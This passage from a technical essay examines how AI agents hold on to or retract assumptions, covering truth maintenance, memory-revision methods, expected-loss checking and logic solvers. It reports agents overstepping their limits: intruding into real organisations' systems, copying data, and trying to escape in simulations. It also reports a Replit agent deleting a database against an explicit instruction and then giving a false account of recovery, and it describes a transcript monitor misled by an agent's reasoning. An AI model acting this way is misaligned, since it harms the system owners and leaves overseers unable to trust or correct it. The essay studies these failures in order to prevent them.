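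Summarising earlier text is another risk in long runs. The software summarised Mythos 5's run twice. After the first summary, the model almost completely stopped acknowledging that its actions might affect real systems, and it published the package during this period. After the second, the rate of acknowledgement jumped to about 40 per cent, then settled near 30. These figures come from one run and concern a doubt, not a restriction. But a summary can presumably also omit an instruction such as "do not touch the customer table", leaving the agent with no sign that its permission was ever limited.

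The wording of a restriction affects how easily it can fail. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The old wording is a factual claim, which the model can discover to be false. It may then conclude that the internet it has found is fake, or that using it breaks no rule. The new wording still applies if the model finds a working connection.

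An agent may break even a clear restriction in ordinary work. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted his production database during a code freeze, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent then told him that a rollback would not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked. His account doesn't establish why the agent broke his instruction or gave him false information about recovery, because the agent's later explanations of its own behaviour are weak evidence of what caused it.

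### What could be undone and what could have been checked

The table compares the five cases. The last column gives the simplest check that would have challenged the assumption.

| Case | Reversibility | Where the defeater was | Simplest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | PyPI removed the package, but the model had already entered the database | In tool results throughout the run | Test whether the internet was real |
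| Opus 4.7 | A company may be able to restore a deleted account, but not the secrecy of copied data | In the model's own remark that the company was real | Ask who had authorised the attack |
| Research model | The owner can repair the system, but the model had already copied files | In the certificates, and later in the company's name | Find out who owned the machine |
| Early Opus 4.6 | The owner can reset the settings, but the model had already read personal information | In the model's own brief doubt about who owned the machines | Find out who owned the machine |
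| Replit agent | A rollback restored the data | In the user's instruction to change nothing | Ask the user |

Much of the lasting harm in these cases came from reading data, even though deleting it seems more dangerous. Lemkin recovered his database, but nobody can undo the exposure of a company's user records once a model has copied them. An agent that asks for confirmation only before deleting something could still cause this kind of harm. Similarly, when Opus 4.7 saw the banner forbidding access, it almost entirely stopped altering things but still read pages or data in a fifth of the replays.

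Checking would have taken little effort compared with the damage. The runs lasted many hours, which left time to check, and the only thing at stake was a flag in an exercise. No operator was available to answer questions, so an agent that couldn't settle the matter itself would have had to leave the task unfinished, which would also have done little harm, provided that the software allowed it.

Checks that take little effort don't always work. The research model used roughly 50,000 tokens trying to work out whether its surroundings were real, and got the wrong answer. When researchers showed the evidence it had collected, piece by piece, to a separate copy of the model, the copy read 66 per cent of it as pointing to the real internet, compared with 31 per cent for the original. More tests would not have helped the original much if it had interpreted the results in the same way. Asking who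 owned the machine might have worked better, because a machine belonging to an unrelated company is off limits whether or not the model can prove that the internet is real.

An agent's mistaken assumption can also mislead its supervisors. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems, in which another Claude model reviews transcripts, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the agent's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about half. To judge independently whether an assumption still holds, a supervisor should therefore look at the evidence before reading the agent's account of it.

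### What the incidents cannot show about frequency

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, or about one in 23,500. Many of those runs may never have presented a defeater, so this figure doesn't measure how often models keep a false assumption when one appears. The search also missed a group of transcripts that included the January incident. A second search covered about 481 million transcripts, most of them unlikely to involve anything similar. It found no further cases "of similar or worse severity", but milder cases may exist.

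Other developers' records might contain more such intrusions. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed theirs, so a company that never searched its transcripts might not hear of one from the victims. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. But according to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens of other incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies, and it wants companies to log them systematically.

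Simulations give much higher rates. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs of an exercise whose only solution was out of bounds. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so 31 and 33 per cent of the time. These rates are probably inflated, because the program running the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the situation was fake.

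Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything and further safeguards apply. Its own results give some reason for caution, though. In simulated software, data and operations work that a model couldn't complete within its permitted environment, Mythos 5 tried to get out 59 per cent of the time, while Mythos 5.1 never did. Nobody knows how often real work gives an agent both an impossible task and a way round its limits. To estimate how often agents keep a defeated assumption, researchers would also have to count the cases where an agent noticed the problem and stopped, which rarely produce an incident report.

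## Storing reasons with conclusions and checking before acting

An agent can retract a conclusion reliably only if something links the conclusion to its evidence. Many of the memories and plans described so far did not include that link. A developer can add it and get the agent to check its conclusions in four steps: record the reasons for each conclusion, mark everything that new evidence affects, work out when a check is worth making, and check the world rather than the agent's notes.

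### Recording what a conclusion rests on

Researchers worked out how a program could record the reasons for its beliefs in the late 1970s. Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes such a system as the part of a reasoning program that stores these reasons and revises the beliefs when a discovery contradicts an assumption.

The system labels a statement IN if the program currently has an adequate reason to believe it, and OUT otherwise. OUT doesn't mean false. After the message about the cached page, both "the backup is OK" and "the backup failed" should be OUT.

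Each reason, or justification, has two lists. It is valid when every statement on the first list is IN and every statement on the second is OUT, and a statement is IN if it has at least one valid justification. Observations such as the green light are IN as soon as the agent makes them. The backup example needs four justifications:

| Statement | Must be IN | Must be OUT |
|---|---|---|
| The page is cached | The engineer reports a cached page | The engineer meant another dashboard |
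| The backup failed | The log records a failure | (nothing) |
| The backup is OK | The light is green | The page is cached; the backup failed |
| The deletion is safe | The backup is OK | (nothing) |

With only the green light, "the backup is OK" and "the deletion is safe" are both IN. When the engineer's message arrives, the system does the following:

1. It labels "the engineer reports a cached page" IN.
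2. It follows the links forward and suspends the label of every statement that might change. These are "the page is cached", "the backup is OK" and "the deletion is safe".
3. It recomputes the suspended labels, starting with any statement whose lists are already settled. "The page is cached" becomes IN, because the report is IN and nobody has corrected it.
4. "The backup is OK" has now lost its only justification, so it becomes OUT.
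5. "The deletion is safe" becomes OUT as well, and the agent's software can cancel the job scheduled for two o'clock.

The correction triggers the same procedure. "The engineer meant another dashboard" becomes IN, so "the page is cached" becomes OUT and the other two statements return to IN. This return is called reinstatement. The last column below shows what happens if the agent has also found the failure entry in the log.

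| Statement | Green light only | After the message | After the correction | Correction, with a failure in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The page is cached | OUT | IN | OUT | OUT |
| The backup failed | OUT | OUT | OUT | IN |
| The backup is OK | IN | OUT | IN | OUT |
| The deletion is safe | IN | OUT | IN | OUT |

A statement can have several justifications. If the agent had also restored a few files from the backup that morning, "the backup is OK" would have a second justification that doesn't involve the dashboard. Both that statement and the deletion would then stay IN when the message arrived. *Toward a Compositional Knowledge Architecture for a Shared Organizational Cortex* (2026) applies the same rule to a company's shared knowledge. Its relabelling processes each statement at most once, which keeps it manageable even when a change affects the whole store.

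Doyle's system also rejects circular support, which is a risk for agents that summarise their own notes. Suppose a note reads "backup confirmed, see Tuesday's summary" and the summary reads "backup confirmed, see notes". Each appears to support the other even after the dashboard evidence is gone. Doyle's system keeps a statement IN only if its support leads back to something outside the circle.

The system is less helpful with an unresolved conflict like the Nixon diamond, because it settles on one consistent set of labels, and which set may depend on which evidence arrived first. The developer therefore has to rank the log above the light, as in the table, or require a further check.

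Johan de Kleer's 1986 version, set out in *An Assumption Based TMS*, stores with each statement every consistent set of assumptions that would support it, whereas Doyle's system holds one current set of labels. The lecture slides *Foundations of Data and Knowledge-based Systems* call each set of assumptions an environment and the collection of environments the statement's label. In the backup example, "the backup is OK" might have two environments, one containing "the page is live" and the other "the test restore was sound". An agent that believes the engineer stops assuming that the page is live, but the second environment is already in the label and still supports the conclusion. When the correction arrives, the agent resumes the assumption without recomputing anything.

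This suits an agent that compares many possibilities, such as which deletions would still be safe if the Dublin store were lost. But the labels can grow very large. If a conclusion needs ten inputs and each input has four alternative assumptions behind it, the label can contain $4^{10}$ sets, over a million. DeCoste (1991) reported such growth in practice and proposed compressing the labels. Doyle's simpler version is enough for most agents, which mainly need to know what holds now.

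Both systems require an exact justification for each step, which a language model doesn't produce. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) argues that rerunning the model later can't recover that justification. Its remedy is for the agent to store a "receipt", a record of an entry's sources, when it writes the entry. With receipts stored, processing the withdrawal of a source in a knowledge graph of 24,381 items took 1 to 21 milliseconds and required no model calls. Items that another source still supported stayed in place.

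For the backup, a usable record would contain:

- the conclusion and the time the agent drew it;
- the dashboard reading, with a link to the original tool result;
- the general rule that green normally means success;
- known ways for the inference to fail, such as a fault in the dashboard;
- whatever relies on the conclusion, including the nine o'clock report and the deletion job;
- any check that the agent started but couldn't finish.

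Unfinished checks are easy to lose. If the agent tried to inspect the backup at noon and the request timed out, the question is still open when the next piece of news arrives. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) therefore includes failed checks when it defines what an agent should revisit:

$$S_t=\operatorname{Desc}^*(C_t\cup D_{t-1})\cap V_{\text{artifact}}.$$

Here $C_t$ is the set of changed sources, $D_{t-1}$ contains the earlier checks that failed, $\operatorname{Desc}^*$ collects everything that descends from them, and $V_{\text{artifact}}$ limits the result to items the agent maintains.

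Before an assistant relies on a statement, the verifier in *Grounded Continuation* (2026) also follows the links backward through the statement's recorded dependencies and rejects the statement if any of them no longer holds. It can't detect problems with dependencies that nobody recorded.

### Marking affected memories when new evidence arrives

Once the records exist, the agent has to apply new evidence to them. A truth maintenance system does this automatically if someone has already linked the evidence to a statement, but an engineer's passing remark about a closed storage account has no such links. Four recent methods handle unlinked evidence in different ways.

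**CUPMEM**, a prototype from Chao and colleagues, revises old memories as soon as a new conversation arrives. It sorts memories about a user into ten areas, such as health, work and transport, each with several slots. A language model extracts what has changed, then looks for old memories that the change might affect. It searches the slots the change directly concerns, other areas related by common sense, and a limited selection from the rest of the store. If a user breaks a leg, for example, the search covers health but also reaches the cycling note under transport.

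The model then makes one of four decisions about each old memory. In the backup example, they would work roughly as follows:

| Decision | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP | The memory still holds | The closed account was for billing data, so the backup note stands |
| STALE | The memory no longer holds and goes into an archive | The company has stopped backing up the customer table |
| REPLACE | A new value takes over | Backups now go to Frankfurt |
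| UNKNOWN | The old value is unsafe to use, but nothing reliable replaces it | The dashboard page is cached |

Marking a memory UNKNOWN is the right response to an undercutting defeater, but a system that can only overwrite one value with another cannot do this. When a later request presupposes something that CUPMEM has marked STALE or UNKNOWN, CUPMEM blocks the presupposition and rebuilds its answer from the memories that are still active.

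On STALE, the test in which later remarks implicitly invalidate older ones, CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent. With CUPMEM, the model scored 91 per cent on direct questions about directly invalidated memories and 89 per cent when the invalidation was indirect. On requests that presupposed the invalidated memories, it scored 78 and 75 per cent respectively. It scored only 32 and 43 per cent when it had to adapt unprompted. Blocking a false presupposition doesn't help when the request contains none, because the model still has to find the new fact and see that it matters.

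Part of that weakness may come from GPT-4o-mini rather than CUPMEM. When Xiong and colleagues ran CUPMEM with a larger Qwen model on 60 of the indirect scenarios, it scored 75 per cent on unprompted behaviour, though the set-up differed in other ways too. Neither test measures how often CUPMEM retires a memory that is still valid, because every question concerns an outdated memory. The ten areas describe a person's life, so a developer would have to write new ones for an agent that manages servers.

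Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, built something closer to Doyle's system. Memories form a graph with two kinds of link, "supports" and "used by". A language model compares new evidence with existing memories and picks out those the evidence directly replaces, which become "superseded". A memory that a superseded one supported then becomes "needs verification", and a decision that used such a memory becomes "historical only". All the original text stays in the store, and the labels only change how readily a search returns it.

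Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases with 300 questions. It answered 99 per cent correctly, compared with 90 per cent for the best alternative. Spreading the change along the links contributed little. Without it, errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance. A separate step that looks for outdated assumptions in the question mattered far more. Removing that step raised errors from 3 to 50 on the 100 questions containing such an assumption.

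The test could hardly have shown a large benefit from the links, because each case had only six old memories and the model usually saw the new evidence anyway. The test also supplied the links ready-made. PACMI marked no valid memory as out of date, but it had little opportunity to make that mistake, because every memory downstream of a superseded one was meant to change.

PACMI's spreading rule applies even when a memory has other support, so a belief based on both the dashboard and a test restore would become "needs verification" when the dashboard failed. That label requires only an extra check, but marking the resulting plan "historical only" could halt valid work.

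The same experiments give a good reason not to overwrite old memories. A method that had a language model rewrite memories in place answered only 42 per cent of questions about the past correctly, while PACMI answered them all correctly. An agent that has to correct an earlier report needs to know what it believed when it made that report.

**TEPA.** Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, give each memory a key, such as "tool for reading CSV files", and a value. Evidence with the same key and a different value counts against the memory. After $s$ confirmations and $f$ contradictions, the estimated probability that the memory still holds is

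$$q=\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

TEPA revokes the memory if $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone would be slow, because a memory with ten confirmations would need 25 contradictions before it was revoked. TEPA therefore also revokes the memory if there are at least three recent outcomes and fewer than 34 per cent of them agree with it.

Partway through the main test, the tool that worked changed without warning. An agent that kept all its memories then succeeded in 21 per cent of tasks, worse than the 31 per cent for an agent with no memory. TEPA succeeded in 95 per cent, and most of its errors came in the first few tasks after the change.

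That delay is acceptable when a failed attempt does little harm, but not for a backup, where a single failure entry should stop the deletion. TEPA also depends on accurate keys, and its success rate fell to 78 per cent when a fifth of them were wrong. A message about a cached page isn't a rival value for "backup status", so TEPA would not connect the two unless the developer had designed the keys to do so. On questions that require combining several facts, TEPA scored 4 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for keeping everything.

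TRACE, a method from Xiong and colleagues, leaves an agent's old memories alone until the agent returns to a task that others have continued. A broad search first proposes events that might have undermined each memory, and a stricter check then judges each pair of memory and event. Surviving memories must also pass tests of permission, date, relevance and source. If the remaining memories don't cover the agent's open obligations, TRACE blocks the return or starts the agent afresh.

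Xiong and colleagues measured both kinds of error in a test where half the old information was still valid and half was outdated. TRACE kept 92.6 to 98.3 per cent of the valid information, depending on the model, and rejected 98.4 to 99.5 per cent of the outdated information. Wiping the agent's memory removed all the outdated information, but also all the valid information. But with one of the Qwen models, the agent with its memory wiped answered 96.4 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 94.3 per cent for TRACE, so a developer who looked only at answers would have seen no benefit from keeping the memory.

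| Method | What triggers a change | Main result | Valid memories wrongly discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUPMEM | Each new conversation | 68.0%, up from 8.7% without it | Not measured |
| PACMI | New evidence, then links | 99%, against 90% for the best alternative | None, but few opportunities |
| TEPA | Repeated contradictions under one key | 95%, against 21% when keeping everything | Not measured directly |
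| TRACE | The agent's return to a task | Rejected at least 98.4% of outdated information | 1.7 to 7.4% |

These results come from different tests, so the percentages can't be used to rank the methods. Xiong and colleagues, however, compared CUPMEM and TRACE directly on the 60 indirect scenarios. CUPMEM scored 80.6 per cent and TRACE 58.9, but CUPMEM used about two million tokens per scenario, four times as many as TRACE. TRACE's score fell from 73.3 per cent for the shortest absences to 43.3 per cent for the longest. When later records explicitly replaced earlier ones, TRACE brought no consistent improvement over ordinary storage.

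An agent with scheduled jobs needs to mark at least some affected conclusions when evidence arrives. A check that runs only when somebody asks a question or the agent returns won't stop a deletion scheduled for 2 a.m.

### Deciding when a check is worth its cost

Marking a memory as uncertain doesn't settle what to do next, because the agent can't check every assumption. Expected losses give a simple rule.

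Let $p$ be the probability that the assumption is wrong, $L$ the loss if the agent acts on it and it is wrong, and $c$ the cost of a reliable check. Acting at once has an expected loss of $pL$. Checking first costs $c$ and avoids the loss. The agent should therefore check when

$$pL>c,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p>\frac{c}{L}.$$

Suppose losing the customer table would cost $10,000 and a check costs $20. The break-even probability of error is then 0.2 per cent, and above that the agent should check before deleting. With the dashboard working, the probability of a good backup was 0.999, so the expected loss from deleting at once was about $10 and the agent could go ahead. After the message about the cached page, the probability is 0.98 and the expected loss is $200, ten times the cost of the check. The agent should now check first, even though the backup is still very likely to be good.

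The rule leaves out what happens after a check finds a problem. If running the backup again costs 50 and always works, the agent has three options:

| Probability of a good backup | Delete at once | Check, and rerun the backup if needed | Rerun the backup without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | **10** | 20 | 50 |
| 0.98 | 200 | **21** | 50 |
| 0.52 | 4,800 | **44** | 50 |
| 0.05 | 9,500 | 68 | **50** |

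The last two rows use the probabilities calculated earlier for a log that records a failure, first with the dashboard working and then with it cached. A check is most valuable when its result is uncertain. In the last row, the agent is almost certain that the backup is bad, so it should run the backup again without checking first.

Many checks miss some problems. If a check detects a share $d$ of them, it is worth making when $pdL>c$, ignoring false alarms. The storage log records 90 per cent of failed backups, so consulting it after the message about the cached page reduces the expected loss by $0.02\times0.9\times10{,}000=180$. If the log records no failure, the probability of a bad backup drops to about 0.2 per cent and the expected loss to about 20. A second, independent check at the same price would then save about as much as it costs. Refreshing the cached dashboard has a $d$ of zero,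 however many times the agent does it.

An agent should also consider everything that depends on the same assumption together when it applies the rule, because applying it to one action at a time can lead the agent to skip a worthwhile check. Suppose it plans to delete forty tables, each worth 10,000, that share a single backup, and checking the backup costs 20. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the backup is bad, each deletion has an expected loss of 10, so the agent would skip the check all forty times. Together the deletions have an expected loss of 400, so the check is worth making.

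The estimate of $p$ should come from records of past backups where possible, not from the model's stated confidence. The estimate of $L$ can be rougher. For a status report that the agent can correct later, $L$ might be 50, and even at 0.98 the expected loss is only 1. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a loss, including any exposure of private data.

A check made at noon may be out of date by the time somebody erases the file at six, so the safest place to check is inside the deletion job, immediately before the step that can't be undone.

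### Checking against the world

An agent with many assumptions and few opportunities to check has to choose among them. Nakayashiki's one-sentence rule about prohibitions is a crude way of doing this. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, propose a more general one called ENVPROBE. The agent keeps a list of beliefs about its surroundings and gives each belief a score at every step:

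$$\rho=\text{importance to the task}+\text{relevance to the next action}+\text{time since last check}+\text{stated uncertainty}.$$

Each part lies between 0 and 1. If the highest score passes a threshold and the agent has checks left, the agent looks up the true value of the belief with that score, corrects the belief and plans again. Otherwise it carries on with the task.

Song and Cai tested this with GPT-4o mini in three simulated environments where conditions kept changing. On tasks with tools that depended on one another, 43.1 per cent of the agent's beliefs were correct at the end with this method, compared with 31.3 per cent when it checked at regular intervals. On tasks involving rooms and routes, the figures were 34.1 and 30.3 per cent. The method helped a weak model, but more than half of its beliefs were still wrong in every case.

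Which beliefs the agent checked mattered more than how many it checked. Accuracy on the tool tasks fell from 43.1 to 27.1 per cent when the agent ignored importance to the task in choosing what to check, and to 31.0 per cent when it ignored relevance to the next action. Accuracy rose to 48.8 per cent when it ignored the model's stated uncertainty. An agent that checks only the beliefs it doubts will miss the false ones it is confident about.

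Better beliefs didn't always improve the agent's results. Each check used up a step, and the version without stated uncertainty completed 8.2 per cent of the tool tasks, compared with 20.5 per cent for the full version. The score also adds its parts, whereas expected loss is probability multiplied by harm. A trivial belief that the agent hasn't checked for days could therefore outrank a slightly doubtful one on which the whole task depends. Multiplying the estimated probability of error by the estimated loss would avoid this, although Song and Cai don't test it.

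**Explicit belief states.** Choosing a belief to check is easier if the agent has written its beliefs down. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced PoS, a framework in which the agent works from a current description of the world rather than from its full history. The description lists the relevant objects, their states and the relations between them, with each entry's source and confidence level. It also lists what the agent still has to find out and achieve. For the backup, an entry might read "last night's backup: unconfirmed; source: cached dashboard", with "find out whether a copy exists" among the open questions.

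After each action, the agent drafts a new description. A second component, using the same language model, checks the draft for entries that contradict one another or the latest observation, and the agent corrects the draft before relying on it. PoS also checks whether the agent is acting without making progress. If the agent is repeating a cycle of actions, for example, PoS rules out the step that restarts the cycle.

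The table gives success rates with Qwen3.7-Plus as the model.

| Test | Full history | Best alternative | PoS | PoS without the consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 62.7% | 72.4% | 88.8% | 73.9% |
| Tasks with long contexts (LOCA-Bench) | 43.6% | 52.6% | 56.4% | 44.6% |
| Diagnosing software faults (RCA-100) | 24.3% | 28.2% | 38.8% | 31.1% |
| Medical diagnosis (ClinDiag) | 38.9% | 41.9% | 45.0% | 44.5% |

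When agents wrote beliefs down without checking them for consistency, they lost most of the benefit on household tasks and nearly all of it on LOCA-Bench. The check made little difference in medical diagnosis. Stronger models had less room to improve on some tasks. For example, GLM-5.3 completed 93.3 per cent of the household tasks when given the full history and 97.0 per cent with PoS.

On the software faults, PoS used 5.06 times as many tokens as an agent reading its full history, mostly to maintain and check the description. The comparison doesn't show how well the simpler agent would have done with the same number of tokens, for example by diagnosing each fault five times and taking the most common answer. The consistency check compares the description only with what the agent has already observed. If the only observation is a cached green light, "the backup succeeded" will pass even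 if the backup failed, so the agent still needs to look at the log.

A robot can check a belief against the world before storing it. Heckman, Biggie and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Consistency Between Foundation-Model Evidence and Geometric Perception in Persistent Robotic Maps*, built a mapping system that rejects a model's claim about an object if the robot's other perception contradicts it at that moment. Of the objects the system recorded as cars in one street dataset, 99.7 per cent were cars, compared with 43.9 per cent when it only adjusted for the model's general reliability. The approach requires a second source that is more trustworthy than the model. For a software agent, that might be the storage system's listing of its files.

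### Whether anyone can list the dependencies

One objection to this procedure is that everyday conclusions, like those about McCarthy's rowboat, depend on too many things to record. "The backup is OK" relies on the dashboard, the disk, the storage account, the encryption key, and the person who pays the bill, among other things.

The objection is right about exceptions, but a record doesn't have to list them all in advance. It has to list what the agent relied on, which is usually short, and in this case is one dashboard reading and one general rule. The record can also include a catch-all such as "nothing is wrong with the dashboard", and a language model can judge whether a new message bears on it. CUPMEM and TRACE both look for connections this way when new information arrives. Doyle's programs could follow only links that somebody had already written, so language models have made this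 part of the problem much easier.

*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) describes a system that checks whether a memory would still hold without the changed fact, and whether other evidence supports it. The paper acknowledges that wrong judgements about dependencies can still cause both missed and needless revisions. Errors add up along a chain. If a model finds each real link 90 per cent of the time, independently, it will trace a change through three links 73 per cent of the time and through six only 53 per cent. A developer can reduce this risk by linking each dangerous action directly to the evidence for it, instead of relying on a long chain of notes. If the software logged everything the model had in front of it, it would miss fewer links, but almost any new information would then trigger a recheck.

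Before an action that could do serious harm, testing a conclusion directly is safer than relying on the recorded reasons for it. If an agent has concluded that last night's backup works, trying to restore a few rows will reveal a problem such as a full disk, a closed account or a lost encryption key, even if nobody recorded that the backup depended on these things. The agent then needs its records mainly to know which actions to hold back and what to correct if the test fails. Permission is harder to test, because querying a server can't establish that its owner agreed to an action. The agent needs a record of the agreement or has to ask the owner.

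## Training models to retract and using logic solvers

Even when an agent stores the reasons for its conclusions and checks them at the right time, a language model must still judge how a new message affects an old conclusion. A developer can try to improve that judgement by training the model, or have the model write the problem as rules and let a logic solver draw the conclusions.

### Rewards from a checker

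In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers that were rewarded. The program that scores ArgGYM's formal problems can also compute rewards, so nobody has to label answers by hand. Deveci and colleagues used this program to train Qwen3.5-4B in reasoning mode. At each of 200 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 18 new problems. The reward was 1 for a completely correct answer and 0 for most others, but on four tasks a partly correct answer could receive up to 0.3.

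Training compares each reward $r_i$ with the mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$ of the rewards for the same problem:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}.$$

A positive $A_i$ makes that answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, $A_i$ is about 1.7 for each right answer and about −0.6 for each wrong one. If all 16 get zero reward, the model has no difference to learn from. Deveci and colleagues therefore favoured types of problem that the model solved about half the time.

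On 1,440 problems held back from training, the share the model solved completely rose from 20.4 to 53.3 per cent. That share rose from 15.5 to 45.2 per cent on combinations of task and level that the model had never practised, and from 6.2 to 38.4 per cent on levels beyond any in training. The gains differed greatly between tasks.

| Task | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
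| All six construction tasks | 24.4 | 80.0 |
| Attack: get an accepted claim overruled | 15.0 | 89.7 |
| Defence: get an attacked claim justified | 21.7 | 89.4 |
| All six analysis tasks | 16.4 | 26.6 |
| Claim status | 13.3 | 33.9 |
| Defeat diagnosis | 15.8 | 24.4 |
| Update: find which claims a change affects | 1.7 | 13.1 |
| Support chain | 47.5 | 47.2 |

The construction tasks may be easier to learn because they accept any edit that works and isn't too long, so one reliable kind of edit can solve many problems. They also specify which claim should be retracted. An agent that reads a message about a cached page has to work out which claim to retract. This is closer to the update task, which the trained model still failed 87 per cent of the time.

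Training did not help the model add priorities under the weakest-link principle. Only 1 of 2,480 attempts at this task earned a reward, and the model solved none of these problems in testing, before or after training. This result fits earlier findings, cited in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), that reinforcement learning amplifies reasoning behaviours a model already shows.

### Why the skill did not become a habit

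The trained model did slightly better on the older tests closest in form to ArgGYM, gaining 1.1 points on BoardgameQA and 1.4 on LogicNMR. It gained 2.0 points on δ-NLI, partly because more of its answers were readable. It lost 2.0 points on LogicBench's yes-or-no questions about default reasoning.

On Belief-R, where a new premise should sometimes overturn an earlier answer, the overall score was 49.9 before training and 49.6 after. When the answer should change, the model revised it correctly 2.4 per cent of the time before training and 1.6 per cent after. It kept about 97 per cent of the answers that should stand.

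Skill at formal defeat might not carry over. An ArgGYM problem supplies all its rules at once, and even the update task is about claims in the problem. The model never has to retract something it has asserted itself, so it is never rewarded for doing so. The problems also label their rules and attacks, whereas an engineer's message does not.

Belief-R is an imperfect test of this explanation, though, because its wording encourages a deductive reading and it leaves out the model's first answer. Running DERELAB before and after training would be a better test, but it isn't among the thirteen outside benchmarks Deveci and colleagues used. Their result also comes from one training run of one small model.

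Rewarding retraction directly might work better. Suppose a model revises correctly 2.4 per cent of the time on every question. The chance that at least one of 16 independent attempts succeeds is then

$$1-0.976^{16}\approx 0.32,$$

so about a third of the problems would give training something to reinforce. DERELAB's program already computes a verdict after every turn and could supply the reward. The training conversations would also need irrelevant updates and bare objections, or the model could earn full marks by giving way to everything.

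Two other training methods are related to retraction but don't quite test it. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) trained agents that write down which answer they believe before they act. On most of its tasks, when the written belief named a single answer but the evidence still allowed several, trained agents committed to an answer on 6.5 to 55.9 per cent of turns, compared with 61.3 to 74.3 per cent for untrained ones. Agents that commit later have fewer conclusions to withdraw, but delaying a conclusion is a different skill from withdrawing one.

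*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) tested a trained agent by editing the evidence behind its answers. In one case, when the passage giving a museum founder's birthplace was removed, the agent correctly replied that the evidence no longer established it. Across edits that changed the meaning, it responded correctly 69.4 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for another method. This is good evidence that the agent's answers depend on the text supplied, but the test doesn't require it to retract an answer partway through a conversation.

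### Training on repaired task records

Hui and colleagues trained an agent on tasks where conditions change partway through, as they do in STT-Arena. They began with 2,212 records of tasks and had a language model repair them by reordering, deleting or rewriting steps. The repairs came in three stages:

1. After a failure, replace blind retries with steps that work out its cause.
2. After a change, look up the current state before continuing.
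3. Before finishing, check that the result meets every requirement.

STT-Agent-4B is Qwen3-4B trained first to imitate the repaired records, then with reinforcement learning on live tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed at each stage.

| Version | Solvable tasks | Impossible tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.7 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Trained on unrepaired records | 19.5 | 47.0 | 23.1 |
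| Trained on repaired records | 19.6 | 61.1 | 25.1 |
| Repaired records, then reinforcement learning | 21.5 | 64.4 | 27.2 |

Nearly all the benefit of the repairs came from the 30 impossible tasks, perhaps only because the agents became more likely to declare tasks impossible. The repairs also cut the average number of tool calls from 32.7 to 15.3, which suggests fewer pointless retries.

Hui and colleagues write in their abstract that STT-Agent-4B outperforms frontier models, but their results don't support this. It scored 27.17 per cent, below all five closed models they tested (31.42 to 35.39 per cent) and three open ones: DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B and, narrowly, GLM-5.1. It beat several much larger open models, but the same procedure produced its training tasks and the test, so its advantage over them may be smaller on other tests.

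### How far an exception should reach

A checker rewards only what it measures, so it can pass a retraction that is too narrow. If one backup fails because a disk was full, an agent could make an exception for that database, for every database on the disk, or for all backups. The first exception would miss the same failure in other databases on that disk, and the last would retract sound conclusions about backups on other disks.

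*DeFAb* (Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez, 2026) built a checker for such edits from a database of biological knowledge. In its revision tasks, a model must add an exception that withdraws one challenged prediction and leaves all the others in place. Simple programs solved all 336 test tasks, including the revision tasks, where an exception naming only the observed case was enough. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol also solved every task. The other four models failed 1,054 times, but in only 36 of those failures did they give a valid answer that didn't achieve the required change. In the rest, they broke the answer format or ran out of space.

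Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test, which names further cases that the exception should cover. Let $W$ be the set of predictions that should go, $\mathcal{E}$ the predictions before the edit and $\mathcal{E}_h$ those after it. A permitted edit passes only if

$$\mathcal{E}\setminus\mathcal{E}_h=W,$$

meaning that it removes exactly the intended predictions. They plan to train models on edits that pass and compare them with models trained on edits that fail, but they have not yet run the experiment. DeFAb so far offers a promising reward and no evidence that training on it works.

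### Handing the reasoning to a solver

Answer set programming is a language for writing rules with exceptions, which a program called a solver then applies. The backup example takes three lines:

```
light_green.
backup_ok :- light_green, not page_cached, not backup_failed.
safe_to_delete :- backup_ok.
```

The first line is a fact. In the second, `:-` means "if", and `not` means that the program can't derive the statement after it. The line means that the backup is OK if the light is green and nothing in the program implies a cached page or a failed backup. It works like the long default rule in Reiter's logic. The solver looks for an answer set, a stable set of conclusions much like one of Reiter's extensions, and here it finds one that contains all three statements.

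Adding the line `page_cached.` and running the program again removes `backup_ok` and `safe_to_delete`. The solver doesn't conclude that the backup failed, so it handles the undercutting defeater correctly. To allow for the engineer's correction, the author can replace that line with two others:

```
engineer_reports_cache.
page_cached :- engineer_reports_cache, not other_dashboard.
```

Adding `other_dashboard.` then brings both conclusions back. The solver computes everything afresh on each run, so its previous answer doesn't affect the new one. The agent's software can also block a deletion unless `safe_to_delete` is in the latest answer set, so that the model can't acknowledge a defeater and then delete the table anyway.

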